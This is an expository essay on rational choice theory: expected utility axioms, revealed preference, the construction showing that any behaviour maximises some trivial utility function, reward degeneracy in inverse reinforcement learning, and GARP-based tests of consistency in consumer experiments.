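# Why any human behaviour can be described as rational, and what that means for inferring human values

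## What does it mean to describe a person as a rational agent?

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence research, a rational agent is one that chooses whatever it believes will best serve its aims. Researchers usually make this precise with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Economists use the model to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Philosophers use it to work out what it takes for a person's aims to be consistent. Some AI researchers use it in reverse, observing what a person does and looking for the utilities that would make the behaviour rational, in the hope that a machine could learn human values this way. An old worry about this approach is that whatever a person does, some utility function will fit it.

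### From preferences to numbers

The model starts with how a person compares options. A person weakly prefers B to A if they find B at least as good as A, and they are indifferent if they also find A at least as good as B. These comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if they find B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they also find C at least as good as A.

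Both conditions have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Having no view on which is better is different from being indifferent between them. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone will happily swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they make both swaps and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. They end up with what they started with, minus the money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

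When both conditions hold, it is easy to assign numbers to a person's options that match their preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that rises up the page is a utility function for her, so numbering three lines 1, 2, 3 works as well as numbering them 1, 50, 51. Utility in this sense only records how Jill ranks her options, and is neither pleasure nor something she is trying to collect. If she takes a banana over an apple, the banana's higher utility is no part of her reason for taking it.

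### Choosing among gambles

Numbers that record only a ranking of outcomes are not enough for comparing gambles, because the gaps between the numbers must also be meaningful. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

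Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the gaps between a person's ranked options by asking about gambles. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. An experimenter offers them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until they don't mind which of the two they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

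This method assumes that people value a lottery by its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from conditions on preferences alone, adding two to completeness and transitivity:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

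Continuity can look absurd where one of the outcomes is death, though people do cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The preferences determine these numbers only up to a positive linear rescaling, which means that one may multiply all of them by the same positive number and add any constant. Putting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would have done just as well, but Bangkok would then have to be 4. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. One consequence is that the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two travellers can share every preference, lotteries included, while Cardiff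 is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other.

In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the probabilities are not given, as is usual outside casinos, and the agent's own degrees of belief are used instead. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introductory text, illustrates the calculation with a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Suppose a good meal is worth +1, hunger −1 and death −100. For someone 80 per cent sure it is a paddy straw, eating it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2 and leaving it has −1, so they leave it. Someone with the same utilities who was 99 per cent sure would eat it, since eating would then have an expected utility of −0.01. The two people want the same things but behave differently because their beliefs differ.

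### Ought, as if, and in the head

The theorem concerns preferences in the abstract and does not establish whether actual people have such preferences or should have them. Writers on rationality often conflate three claims: that people should choose according to such preferences, that they behave as if they do, and that their brains compute utilities.

The "ought" claim treats expected utility as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates this use, a theory of how people should decide, from the use common in classical economics, a theory of how they do decide. Money pumps belong with the advice. They give a reason to avoid circular preferences, and they are no evidence that people succeed in avoiding them. A famous pair of choices, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, puts pressure on the advice as well as the description.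 One ticket in a hundred will win, and the prizes are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 and lottery 3 to lottery 4. Independence rules out this combination, because the lotteries in each pair differ only in the first two columns, and those columns are the same in both pairs. Many people who see the conflict still don't consider the choices irrational.

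The "as if" claim is only about behaviour. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, traces it to a 1948 paper in which Savage and Milton Friedman responded to the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying insurance. They hypothesised that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and held that the only test of this hypothesis is whether it predicts the relevant decisions accurately enough. On this reading, the claim can be true of someone who decides by habit or because a relative told them to.

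Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, think that hardly anyone believes the mind is literally a utility-maximising algorithm, and they call this view a straw man that critics of rationality like to attack. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a milder version. They argue that the beliefs and preferences in economic models stand for real mental states, much as electrons in physics stand for something real that nobody observes directly. This does not commit them to the view that the brain performs any calculations.

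Some neuroscientists do go that far, or nearly. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, encode the subjective value of the goods an animal is offered and of the good it chooses. He contrasts this with economics, where utility is only an "as if" concept. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes an early clue: neurons there responded to an odour associated with a particular juice, and responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, from February 2026, electrical stimulation experiments have since linked activity in the region causally to choice. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the region has given conflicting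 results.

The meaning of the recordings is also disputed. Piantadosi and Hayden showed that for some choices, a cruder rule of deciding only on the feature where the options differ most gives the same answers as computing utilities. Padoa-Schioppa replied that the rule fails for a choice between apple juice and orange juice, because flavours have no common scale on which to differ. He seems right about juice, but a value signal for drinks in a monkey's brain is much narrower than a single utility function covering everything a person cares about. The "as if" claim doesn't depend on either.

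It is easy to slide from claiming that people should obey the axioms of rational choice to claiming that they do. Blume and Easley complain that undergraduate textbooks defend transitivity with a money pump and then use transitivity to describe how shoppers behave. Starmer finds a subtler case in a 1952 paper by Friedman and Savage, which offers the axioms' intuitive appeal as indirect evidence that people obey them. But the fact that someone would not deliberately break a rule does not imply that they probably keep it. That inference also requires evidence that people rarely act against principles they endorse.

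### Reading preferences off choices

Choices are easier to observe than preferences, so economists have long tried to infer preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to rid the theory of consumer choice of subjective states, which empiricists of the time distrusted. If Mimi takes x when she could have had y, she has revealed that she likes x at least as much as y. If her choices across different menus meet a consistency condition, an economist can use them to construct a complete and transitive ranking in which no available option ranks above the one she chose. She then acts as if she were maximising that ranking.

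People choose among the options they believe they have. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison in the tomb because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only drugged and he could have eloped with her. If we ignored his false belief, his choice would seem to reveal that he prefers death to eloping with her. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses the case to argue that choices are evidence about preferences only when combined with assumptions about beliefs.

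How much this matters depends on what revealed preference means. Dietrich and List distinguish the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists may use from the more radical thesis that, as far as economics is concerned, there is nothing behind the choices. Someone who accepts only the restriction on evidence can still say that Romeo wanted Juliet and that his choice was a poor guide to what he wanted. On the radical thesis there is no such fact about what he wanted, so anyone hoping to learn a person's values by watching them has nothing to learn beyond the choices themselves.

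### Outcomes, histories, policies and rewards

An outcome is whatever the utility function ranks, and its description can be coarse ("a cup of coffee") or fine ("a cup of coffee at 7 a.m. with cereal"). Many people who could not rank coffee against beer in general can easily rank them at breakfast. The standard advice is to include in the outcome everything that matters to the agent.

A history is the full sequence of states and actions up to some moment, or over a whole life. For example, a person is tired in the kitchen and makes coffee, then is awake at the desk and starts work. A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in every situation, including those that never arise. "Coffee if there is milk, tea if there isn't" is a policy, but if the milk never runs out, an observer will never see the person choose tea.

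A reward function assigns a number to each pair of a state and an action, and the agent is assumed to maximise the total over time. If drinking a cup of coffee when tired earns +1 and drinking one when wide awake earns −1, a person who drinks two cups when tired and one when wide awake earns a total of 1 that day. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by maximising reward, usually work with rewards, while decision theorists work with utilities over outcomes.

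Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, connect utility and reward by treating entire histories as outcomes. If an agent's preferences over lotteries between histories meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a utility function over histories exists, and we can define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility. When we add these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of an empty one. Each reward may depend on everything that happened before. For someone who wants exactly one coffee a day, the first cup has a reward of +1 and the second −1, even if the kitchen looks the same both times. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition. Adding a given experience to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by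 a fixed factor, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that experience.

These conditions restrict how a person's wants fit together, but not what the person may want. When the outcomes are whole histories, the conditions rule out very little. Someone who appears to be going round in circles might simply like that exact route, and there is always a utility function that ranks whatever the person does highest. Even in the ordinary case, as Blume and Easley point out, the ranking that revealed preference recovers only redescribes the choices already made, and an observer cannot use it alone to predict what the person would pick from a new menu. The statement that people behave as if they maximise utility may therefore be true whatever they do.

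## How can any behaviour be made to count as perfectly rational?

We can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour by listing what a person does in every situation and awarding them a point each time they do it. They earn every available point, so by this measure they never make a mistake. Rohin Shah (2018) used this method in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to make an argument about AI systems, but it works for anything that acts.

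### The trivial utility function

Take any policy and call it π. For every history h, and every action a that the agent could take after it, let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The trivial utility function for a policy π gives 1 point for each action that π would take and 0 for any other, and the utility of a whole history is the sum of its points. π maximises this utility because it earns 1 at every step, which is the most any action can earn. Over T steps π scores T, and no policy can score more. A policy loses a point each time it departs from π, but one that differs from π only in situations that never arise ties with it.

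Even if the agent cannot foresee which state comes next, π earns a point in whichever state occurs, so its expected score is T whatever the probabilities. The agent's beliefs therefore do not affect this score. Romeo's belief that Juliet was dead made his choice a poor guide to what he wanted, but his trivial utility function gives him a point for taking the poison whether she is dead or drugged.

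The recipe assumes that the policy picks one action in each situation. If someone tosses a coin to choose between tea and coffee, we can award a point for either drink. Tossing the coin is then optimal, but so is always having tea. Expected utility can't make tossing the coin the only optimal choice, because a random mixture of options is never worth more than the best option in it.

Shah argues that most of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern lotteries. An observer who only sees an agent bring about one history instead of another sees no lotteries, and can satisfy the remaining conditions by ranking the chosen history above the others. The theorem is more useful to someone who already has preferences over outcomes and wants to know how to act when unsure what will happen.

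### A smoker's week

Suppose a woman who says she wants to stop smoking smokes on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday evenings and abstains on Wednesday. To keep the sums easy, suppose that what she does each evening depends only on the day. Her trivial utility function gives a point for smoking on each of those four evenings and a point for abstaining on Wednesday. Here is how it scores her actual week and three others:

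| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Smoking every evening | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Abstaining every evening | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoking only on Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two options on each of five evenings, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible weeks. For any week we choose, we can define a utility function that gives every week one point for each evening on which it matches the chosen week. The chosen week scores 5, and every other week scores at most 4 because it differs on at least one evening. Each of the 32 weeks is therefore the single best week under the utility function defined from it.

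One of those 32 functions corresponds to the week she says she wants, with no cigarettes at all. Under that function her actual week scores 1, and the only worse week is one in which she smokes every evening. Her behaviour is therefore flawless under one utility function and close to the worst possible under another. We cannot tell from her five evenings which function is hers, because we can describe them equally well as success at the first or failure at the second.

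Her saying that she wants to stop doesn't settle the matter, because saying so is also behaviour, and the recipe can assign a point to that too. It would then describe her as valuing both smoking on four evenings out of five and telling people that she would like to give up.

Offering her gambles would not prove her irrational either. Under the utility function in the table, smoking every evening for certain is worth 4. A gamble with an 80 per cent chance of her actual week and a 20 per cent chance of smoking only on Wednesday is also worth 4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0), so she should be indifferent between the two. Nobody is likely to offer her this gamble, but if somebody did and she had a clear preference, we could add that choice to the record and build a new trivial utility function that includes it.

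### Agents that want nothing

Shah illustrates how little the recipe requires with three odd agents: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a table listing a randomly chosen action for every possible history. Each perfectly maximises its own trivial utility function, yet none seems to be trying to achieve anything. Shah adds that there is no particular way to exploit these agents, and that it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean, because they do not appear to have preferences that someone could use against them.

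These agents can be intelligent. Shah imagines one with an inner part that predicts the future very accurately and works out how to change it, but has no effect on what the agent does. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the agent's intelligence or the mathematics of utility.

We can't show that the twitching robot has preferences just by asking how it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. Shah points out that we could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock. If we say that a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that applies to the robot but not to the rock, and the utility function doesn't provide one.

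Shah criticised the argument that advanced AI will be dangerous because a very intelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser and such maximisers are dangerous. He calls the first step a "vacuous constraint", since everything looks like an expected utility maximiser under some utility function. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces Shah's case to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks it misses a connection between coherent preferences and goals. This disagreement is about what tests of rationality an agent could fail.

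### Earlier versions of the recipe

Shah did not claim to have invented the construction, and Grace (2021), who retells it with a creature twitching on the ground, also notes that others described it earlier. One earlier version comes from a 2010 argument on the internet forum LessWrong. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala (2010) conceded that some "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but thought that other models would be more useful and less misleading. His example was decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention shifts among the possible consequences of each option until support for one option reaches a threshold and the person acts.

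A commenter, Tim Tyler, replied that utility functions can imitate any rival model, provided a computer can run it. Call the rival model M. Tyler's "wrapper" goes round it as follows:

1. Give M the same sensory information that the person receives.
2. See which action M produces.
3. List all the possible actions, and assign 1 to the action M produced and 0 to the rest.
4. Perform the action with the highest number.

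The result behaves exactly as M does, and it picks the action with the highest utility at every moment. It need not be much more complex than M, because the extra steps add very little length. This matters when researchers look for the simplest way to split behaviour into a reward function and a planner that acts on it.

Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not to decisions, since a decision only changes the chances of various outcomes. Tyler answered that an agent controls only its actions, and that the rest of the world responds according to physical law. His answer holds up mathematically, because a history contains actions as well as states, so a function of histories can reward actions directly. It is less convincing as a description of people, who mostly care about where their actions lead. The smoker might want the calm that follows a cigarette, or the company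 outside the pub, and the wrapper represents neither unless M already does.

In a draft of *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) gave an all-or-nothing version of the recipe. Utility is 1 if every action in the history is the one the agent would take, and 0 otherwise. The smoker's actual week would score 1 and the other 31 weeks would each score 0. Every agent therefore maximises some utility function over its histories, so the only patterns of behaviour such maximisers could share are ones common to all agents. Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to show that they share some characteristic pattern, but his construction rules this out.

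In a similar dispute among economists, Quiggin (2011), in *The poverty of rationality*, attacked Stephen Williamson for insisting that good economic models must show people optimising while also holding that any possible behaviour involves optimisation. On that definition, Quiggin pointed out, Keynesian, Marxist and even Freudian models meet the requirement, so it is "entirely devoid of content". He added that any consistent pattern of choice amounts to maximising some function.

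Waldmann, in *Zombie Rationality*, thought Quiggin was too cautious and could have dropped the word "consistent". His proof begins by supposing that no utility function can justify certain series of actions. It then considers an agent that wants only to make trouble for people who build rational choice models. The agent gets one unit of utility for carrying out any of those series and nothing for anything else. Carrying one out is then the best thing it can do, so a utility function does justify it. This contradicts the supposition, so there can be no such series.

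Waldmann also explains that if a person's utility function appears to vary over time, we can make the date one of its inputs and call the result a single fixed function. The smoker, who seems to waver between wanting cigarettes and wanting to quit, can then be described as having one unchanging preference: to smoke on Mondays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Fridays.

### A utility function that is the same for everything

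An even simpler way to make behaviour optimal is to give every outcome the same utility. If every evening is worth 7 whether or not the smoker smokes, each of the 32 possible weeks totals 35 and none of them is a mistake. Her actual week is no longer better than all the others, as it was under the trivial utility function, but it is still optimal because no other week is better.

This case causes trouble in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that tries to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They let each state have a reward, listed in R, and discount future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent follows its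 policy, and let Pₐ be the table when it takes some other action a instead. The long-run value of each state under the policy is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix, and the policy is optimal if and only if

(P − Pₐ)V ≥ 0

in every state and for every alternative action a. In words, the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Now give every state the same reward c. Every state then has the same value, c/(1 − γ), so all actions lead to equally valuable states. The left-hand side is zero, and the condition holds for any policy at all.

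*Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field, calls solutions of this kind "silly", but an algorithm that searches only for a reward function that fits the behaviour has no basis for rejecting them. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. More observation won't solve it, because the reward function remains undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

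Ng and Russell's remedy is to prefer reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This rules out the constant function, which scores every policy equally. It would not rule out the trivial utility function, which scores every departure from the observed behaviour a full point lower. Ng and Russell avoid that function because their rewards depend only on the state, so an action cannot earn a point in itself. They impose this restriction on what the agent may care about before looking at any behaviour.

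### Why it predicts nothing

Suppose we want to know whether the woman will smoke on Saturday. Her trivial utility function covers only Monday to Friday. It gives the point to whatever she does, so we cannot extend it to Saturday without already knowing whether she will smoke.

Defining the function also takes more information about the first five days than anyone could collect by watching. If her choice can depend on what she did on earlier evenings as well as on the day, there is one possible situation on Monday, two on Tuesday, four on Wednesday, eight on Thursday and sixteen on Friday, which makes 31 in all. An observer sees her in only five of them and can't tell what she would have done in the other 26, so 2²⁶ policies, or about 67 million, would produce exactly the week she had. These policies differ on, for example, whether a cigarette on Wednesday would have led to one on Thursday,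 which a friend trying to help her would want to know.

One of Tyler's critics on the forum complained that a utility function of this kind "enables no predictions" and is therefore not a model at all. This is right about a function that someone builds from a record of past behaviour, but not about one they state beforehand. If someone had announced on Sunday that the woman's utility function was the one in the table, they would have ruled out 31 of the 32 possible weeks, and her actual week would have been strong evidence for their claim. The claim that she maximises some utility function or other rules out no weeks, so no week can be evidence for it.

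### A common language or a painted target

The critics compared the trivial utility function to a well-known trick described in *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* (2010). A man shoots at a barn wall and then draws a target round the spot where most of his bullets landed, so the target is no evidence that he can shoot accurately.

Tyler thought the comparison missed his point, because his wrapper starts with a working model of a person rather than a record of what the person did. If the model can predict tomorrow's behaviour, so can the wrapped version. Decision field theory, for instance, can predict that people with little time to decide will tend to stick with the status quo, and a wrapped version would predict the same. The wrapper is therefore not circular, but removing the step that assigns the utilities would leave the predictions unchanged. Sotala made much the same reply, that we would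 still mainly be interested in the model inside.

Sotala also asked what anyone gains from the wrapping. Tyler answered that it provides a general framework that can represent any agent a computer can simulate, so researchers can apply general theorems and compare, for example, a human's utility function with a machine's. Another commenter objected that this approach makes atoms agents that want to follow Brownian motion. Tyler replied that "utility" in such contexts is just a name for whatever is being optimised.

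A common language is useful if statements made in it are informative, and statements about trivial utility functions aren't. Suppose the smoker has a neighbour who smokes only on Wednesdays. Their trivial utility functions differ for every evening of the week, but we could learn that by watching when each of them smokes. Comparing the functions doesn't show whether the neighbour dislikes cigarettes or can only afford one a week. Utility functions that did show this would be worth comparing, but we would first have to find them by another method.

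Because Tyler's format can describe any behaviour, knowing that a system fits it gives us no reason to expect any particular behaviour. Shah thinks we would have such a reason if we knew that an agent contained an explicit utility function and used it to decide what to do. The function would have to be fairly simple for the agent to represent it, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. But being able to fit a utility function to an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent contains one.

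Quiggin complained that Williamson switched between the two meanings of rationality. Williamson built models using the demanding textbook meaning, in which people have definite and stable preferences, but switched to the meaning that is true of everybody when critics produced evidence against the textbook one. Waldmann (2005) had already endorsed Quiggin's advice for avoiding this kind of confusion, which was to stop using the word "rational" and say what one means.

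## When can a test of rationality be failed?

Any behaviour fits the claim that a person maximises some utility function if the function may rank anything. Evidence can refute the claim once we decide in advance what counts as an outcome and compare the person's choices across several situations that offer the same outcomes.

Suppose the outcomes are an apple, a pear and a quince, and someone picks one fruit from each of the three possible pairs. Setting ties aside, there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them match a ranking of the fruits. The other two go in a circle, such as apple over pear, pear over quince and quince over apple, and no assignment of numbers to the three fruits fits them. With five fruits there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, only 120 of which match a ranking. With ten fruits, about one pattern in ten million matches a ranking. A trivial utility function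 could fit a circular pattern only by assigning values to outcomes such as "a quince when the alternative was an apple", which we ruled out by defining the outcomes as just the fruits.

### Two shopping trips

People rarely face every possible pair of options, so economists often look for inconsistency in what people buy. Suppose a shopper has 5 coins a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 coin and a pear costs 2, and she buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear. She spends all 5 coins each day, but the other day's bundle would have cost only 4.

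On Monday she could therefore have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining coin on a third apple. She chose (1, 2) when (3, 1) was available, so any utility function u that fits her choice must have u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1). If she always prefers more fruit to less, then u(3, 1) > u(2, 1). Together these give

u(1, 2) > u(2, 1).

On Tuesday she could have bought (1, 2) plus a third pear, so the same reasoning gives u(2, 1) > u(1, 2). The two results contradict each other, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

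This proof assumes that more fruit is better, which excludes the function that gives everything the same utility. It also assumes that a bundle is worth the same to her on both days. She bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, so perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality. We could fit her behaviour by treating price as part of the outcome, but we would then be testing a different hypothesis.

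### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat extended this reasoning to any number of goods and purchases. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives a modern statement of his method. Let pᵢ be the list of prices on occasion i and xᵢ the bundle the person bought. Then pᵢ·xⱼ is the cost of another bundle xⱼ at those prices.

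- Buying xᵢ directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more, that is, if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ. The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less.
- A chain of direct preferences, for x₁ over x₂, x₂ over x₃ and so on, reveals a preference for the first bundle over the last.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if someone's purchases reveal a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, directly or through a chain, they do not also directly reveal a strict preference for xⱼ over xᵢ. The shopper violates GARP with only two purchases. Chains matter when there are three or more goods, because the preferences revealed can then form a longer cycle even though no two purchases conflict.

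Afriat's theorem is that the following statements about a finite set of purchases are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some continuous and concave utility function that increases with the quantity of goods fits all the purchases. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)
- There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ, with every λᵢ above zero, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases i and j.

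In the last statement, Uᵢ is the utility of bundle i and λⱼ is the value of an extra coin on occasion j. Bundle i can be better than bundle j by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost on occasion j. For our shopper, Monday is occasion 1 and Tuesday is occasion 2. The rejected bundle was one coin cheaper each day, so the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both numbers are positive. A computer can run the same check on hundreds of purchases.

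Failing GARP shows that someone is not maximising any increasing utility function over bundles. Passing it does not identify what they want because, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, many different utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

### How close people come to passing

Most people who make many choices violate the axiom at least once, so economists also measure how severe the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we treat a purchase as preferred only to bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent, rather than to everything they could afford. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The bundle our shopper turned down each day cost four fifths of her budget, so her index is 0.8. Economists interpret this to mean that she wastes up to a fifth of her money. Anyone who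 satisfies GARP scores 1, but *Revealed Rationality* points out that a person can also score 1 while violating GARP if a bundle they rejected cost exactly as much as the one they bought.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied between choices. At the end, a computer randomly picked one choice and one of its two accounts to pay out. The average index was 0.881, so removing a typical person's contradictions meant cutting their budgets by about 12 per cent. People on high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above those on low incomes, and younger people scored 5.1 points above older ones.

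In the same study, households tended to be richer when the person managing their finances was more consistent. An index one standard deviation higher for that person went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among households with similar incomes and education. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions.

Choices can be consistent without being sensible. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the exchange rate, scores a perfect 1 because they maximise the utility function "points in the first account". Yet both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the exchange rate favours the second account, this person gets fewer points for the same chance of winning. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's data with the two accounts swapped, and required one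 utility function to fit both halves. The average index fell to 0.733.

A good score also means little if someone choosing at random would usually get one. This makes our shopper's two trips a weak test. If she can buy fractions of a fruit, she contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 5/3 apples on Monday and fewer than 5/3 pears on Tuesday. Each condition covers a third of the ways to spend her coins, so a random shopper fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars simulated random choosers to check how demanding a test is.

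Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used this check on 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers made 22 choices between two accounts, much like the Dutch ones. The researchers also had records of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. To see who did better than chance, they reshuffled each person's spending pattern across the budgets thousands of times. They counted someone as approximately maximising utility if fewer than 5% of the reshuffled versions beat the person's actual score.

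| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| People with no violation of GARP | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Simulated random scores above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People who beat their own reshuffled choices | 77% | 23% |

The average scores were almost the same in the experiment and the supermarket, but the experimental scores are much better evidence of maximising, because most shoppers' supermarket records were hard to tell apart from reshuffled versions of the same records. A person's score in one setting also did not predict their score in the other, which casts some doubt on the idea that the index measures a general ability.

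Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, doubts that idea for another reason. In his experiment, less sophisticated people often followed simple rules and looked consistent, while more sophisticated people deliberately varied their choices and looked inconsistent.

Tests also become easier to pass as the number of goods grows. In Crawford and Tian's example with two budgets, 82 per cent of the possible choices over two goods satisfy GARP, rising to 95 per cent with a third good. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that fail shrinks exponentially with the number of goods. Choices fail only when spending leans heavily towards particular goods, and most ways of dividing money among many goods are fairly even. A household that passes on its purchases of a hundred different products may therefore have given very little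 evidence that it is rational.

Stricter hypotheses fail more often. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three possible events. The participants knew that one event had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were split. Only 20 participants (13 per cent) made choices that perfectly fit some increasing utility function, and none perfectly fit expected utility with equal probabilities for the three events. About 29 per cent fit that version of expected utility when the index only has to exceed 0.9.

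Most people in these studies do not exactly maximise an increasing utility function over what they buy or win. The hypothesis that they do is still a fairly good approximation in experiments, where most participants choose far more consistently than they would at random.

### The money pump

An inconsistent person may also be easy to exploit. The money pump in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) works on someone whose preferences among an apple, a pear and a quince are circular. The person pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original apple and less money.

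A trader could exploit our shopper in a similar way. The bundle (1, 2) costs 4 coins at Tuesday's prices, and she pays 5 for it at Monday's. The bundle (2, 1) costs 4 at Monday's prices, and she pays 5 for it at Tuesday's. The trader could buy each bundle for 4 coins and sell it to her for 5, making a profit of 2 of the 10 coins she spends. Economists call this proportion, here 20 per cent, the money pump index. When Chen and colleagues calculated it for their supermarket customers, the ranking was nearly the same as with Afriat's index.

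A money pump works only if the victim regards the apple at the end as no better than the apple at the start. Otherwise they may have got what they paid for. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The passenger is back where they started with less money, but they got the trip to Paris they wanted.

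### Payoffs and utility

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, thinks debates about rationality confuse two claims. One is that people maximise manifest payoffs, meaning rewards such as money whose value everyone involved can see. The other is that people maximise utility, which nobody can observe. He argues that experiments have refuted the first claim, but that no experiment could refute the second.

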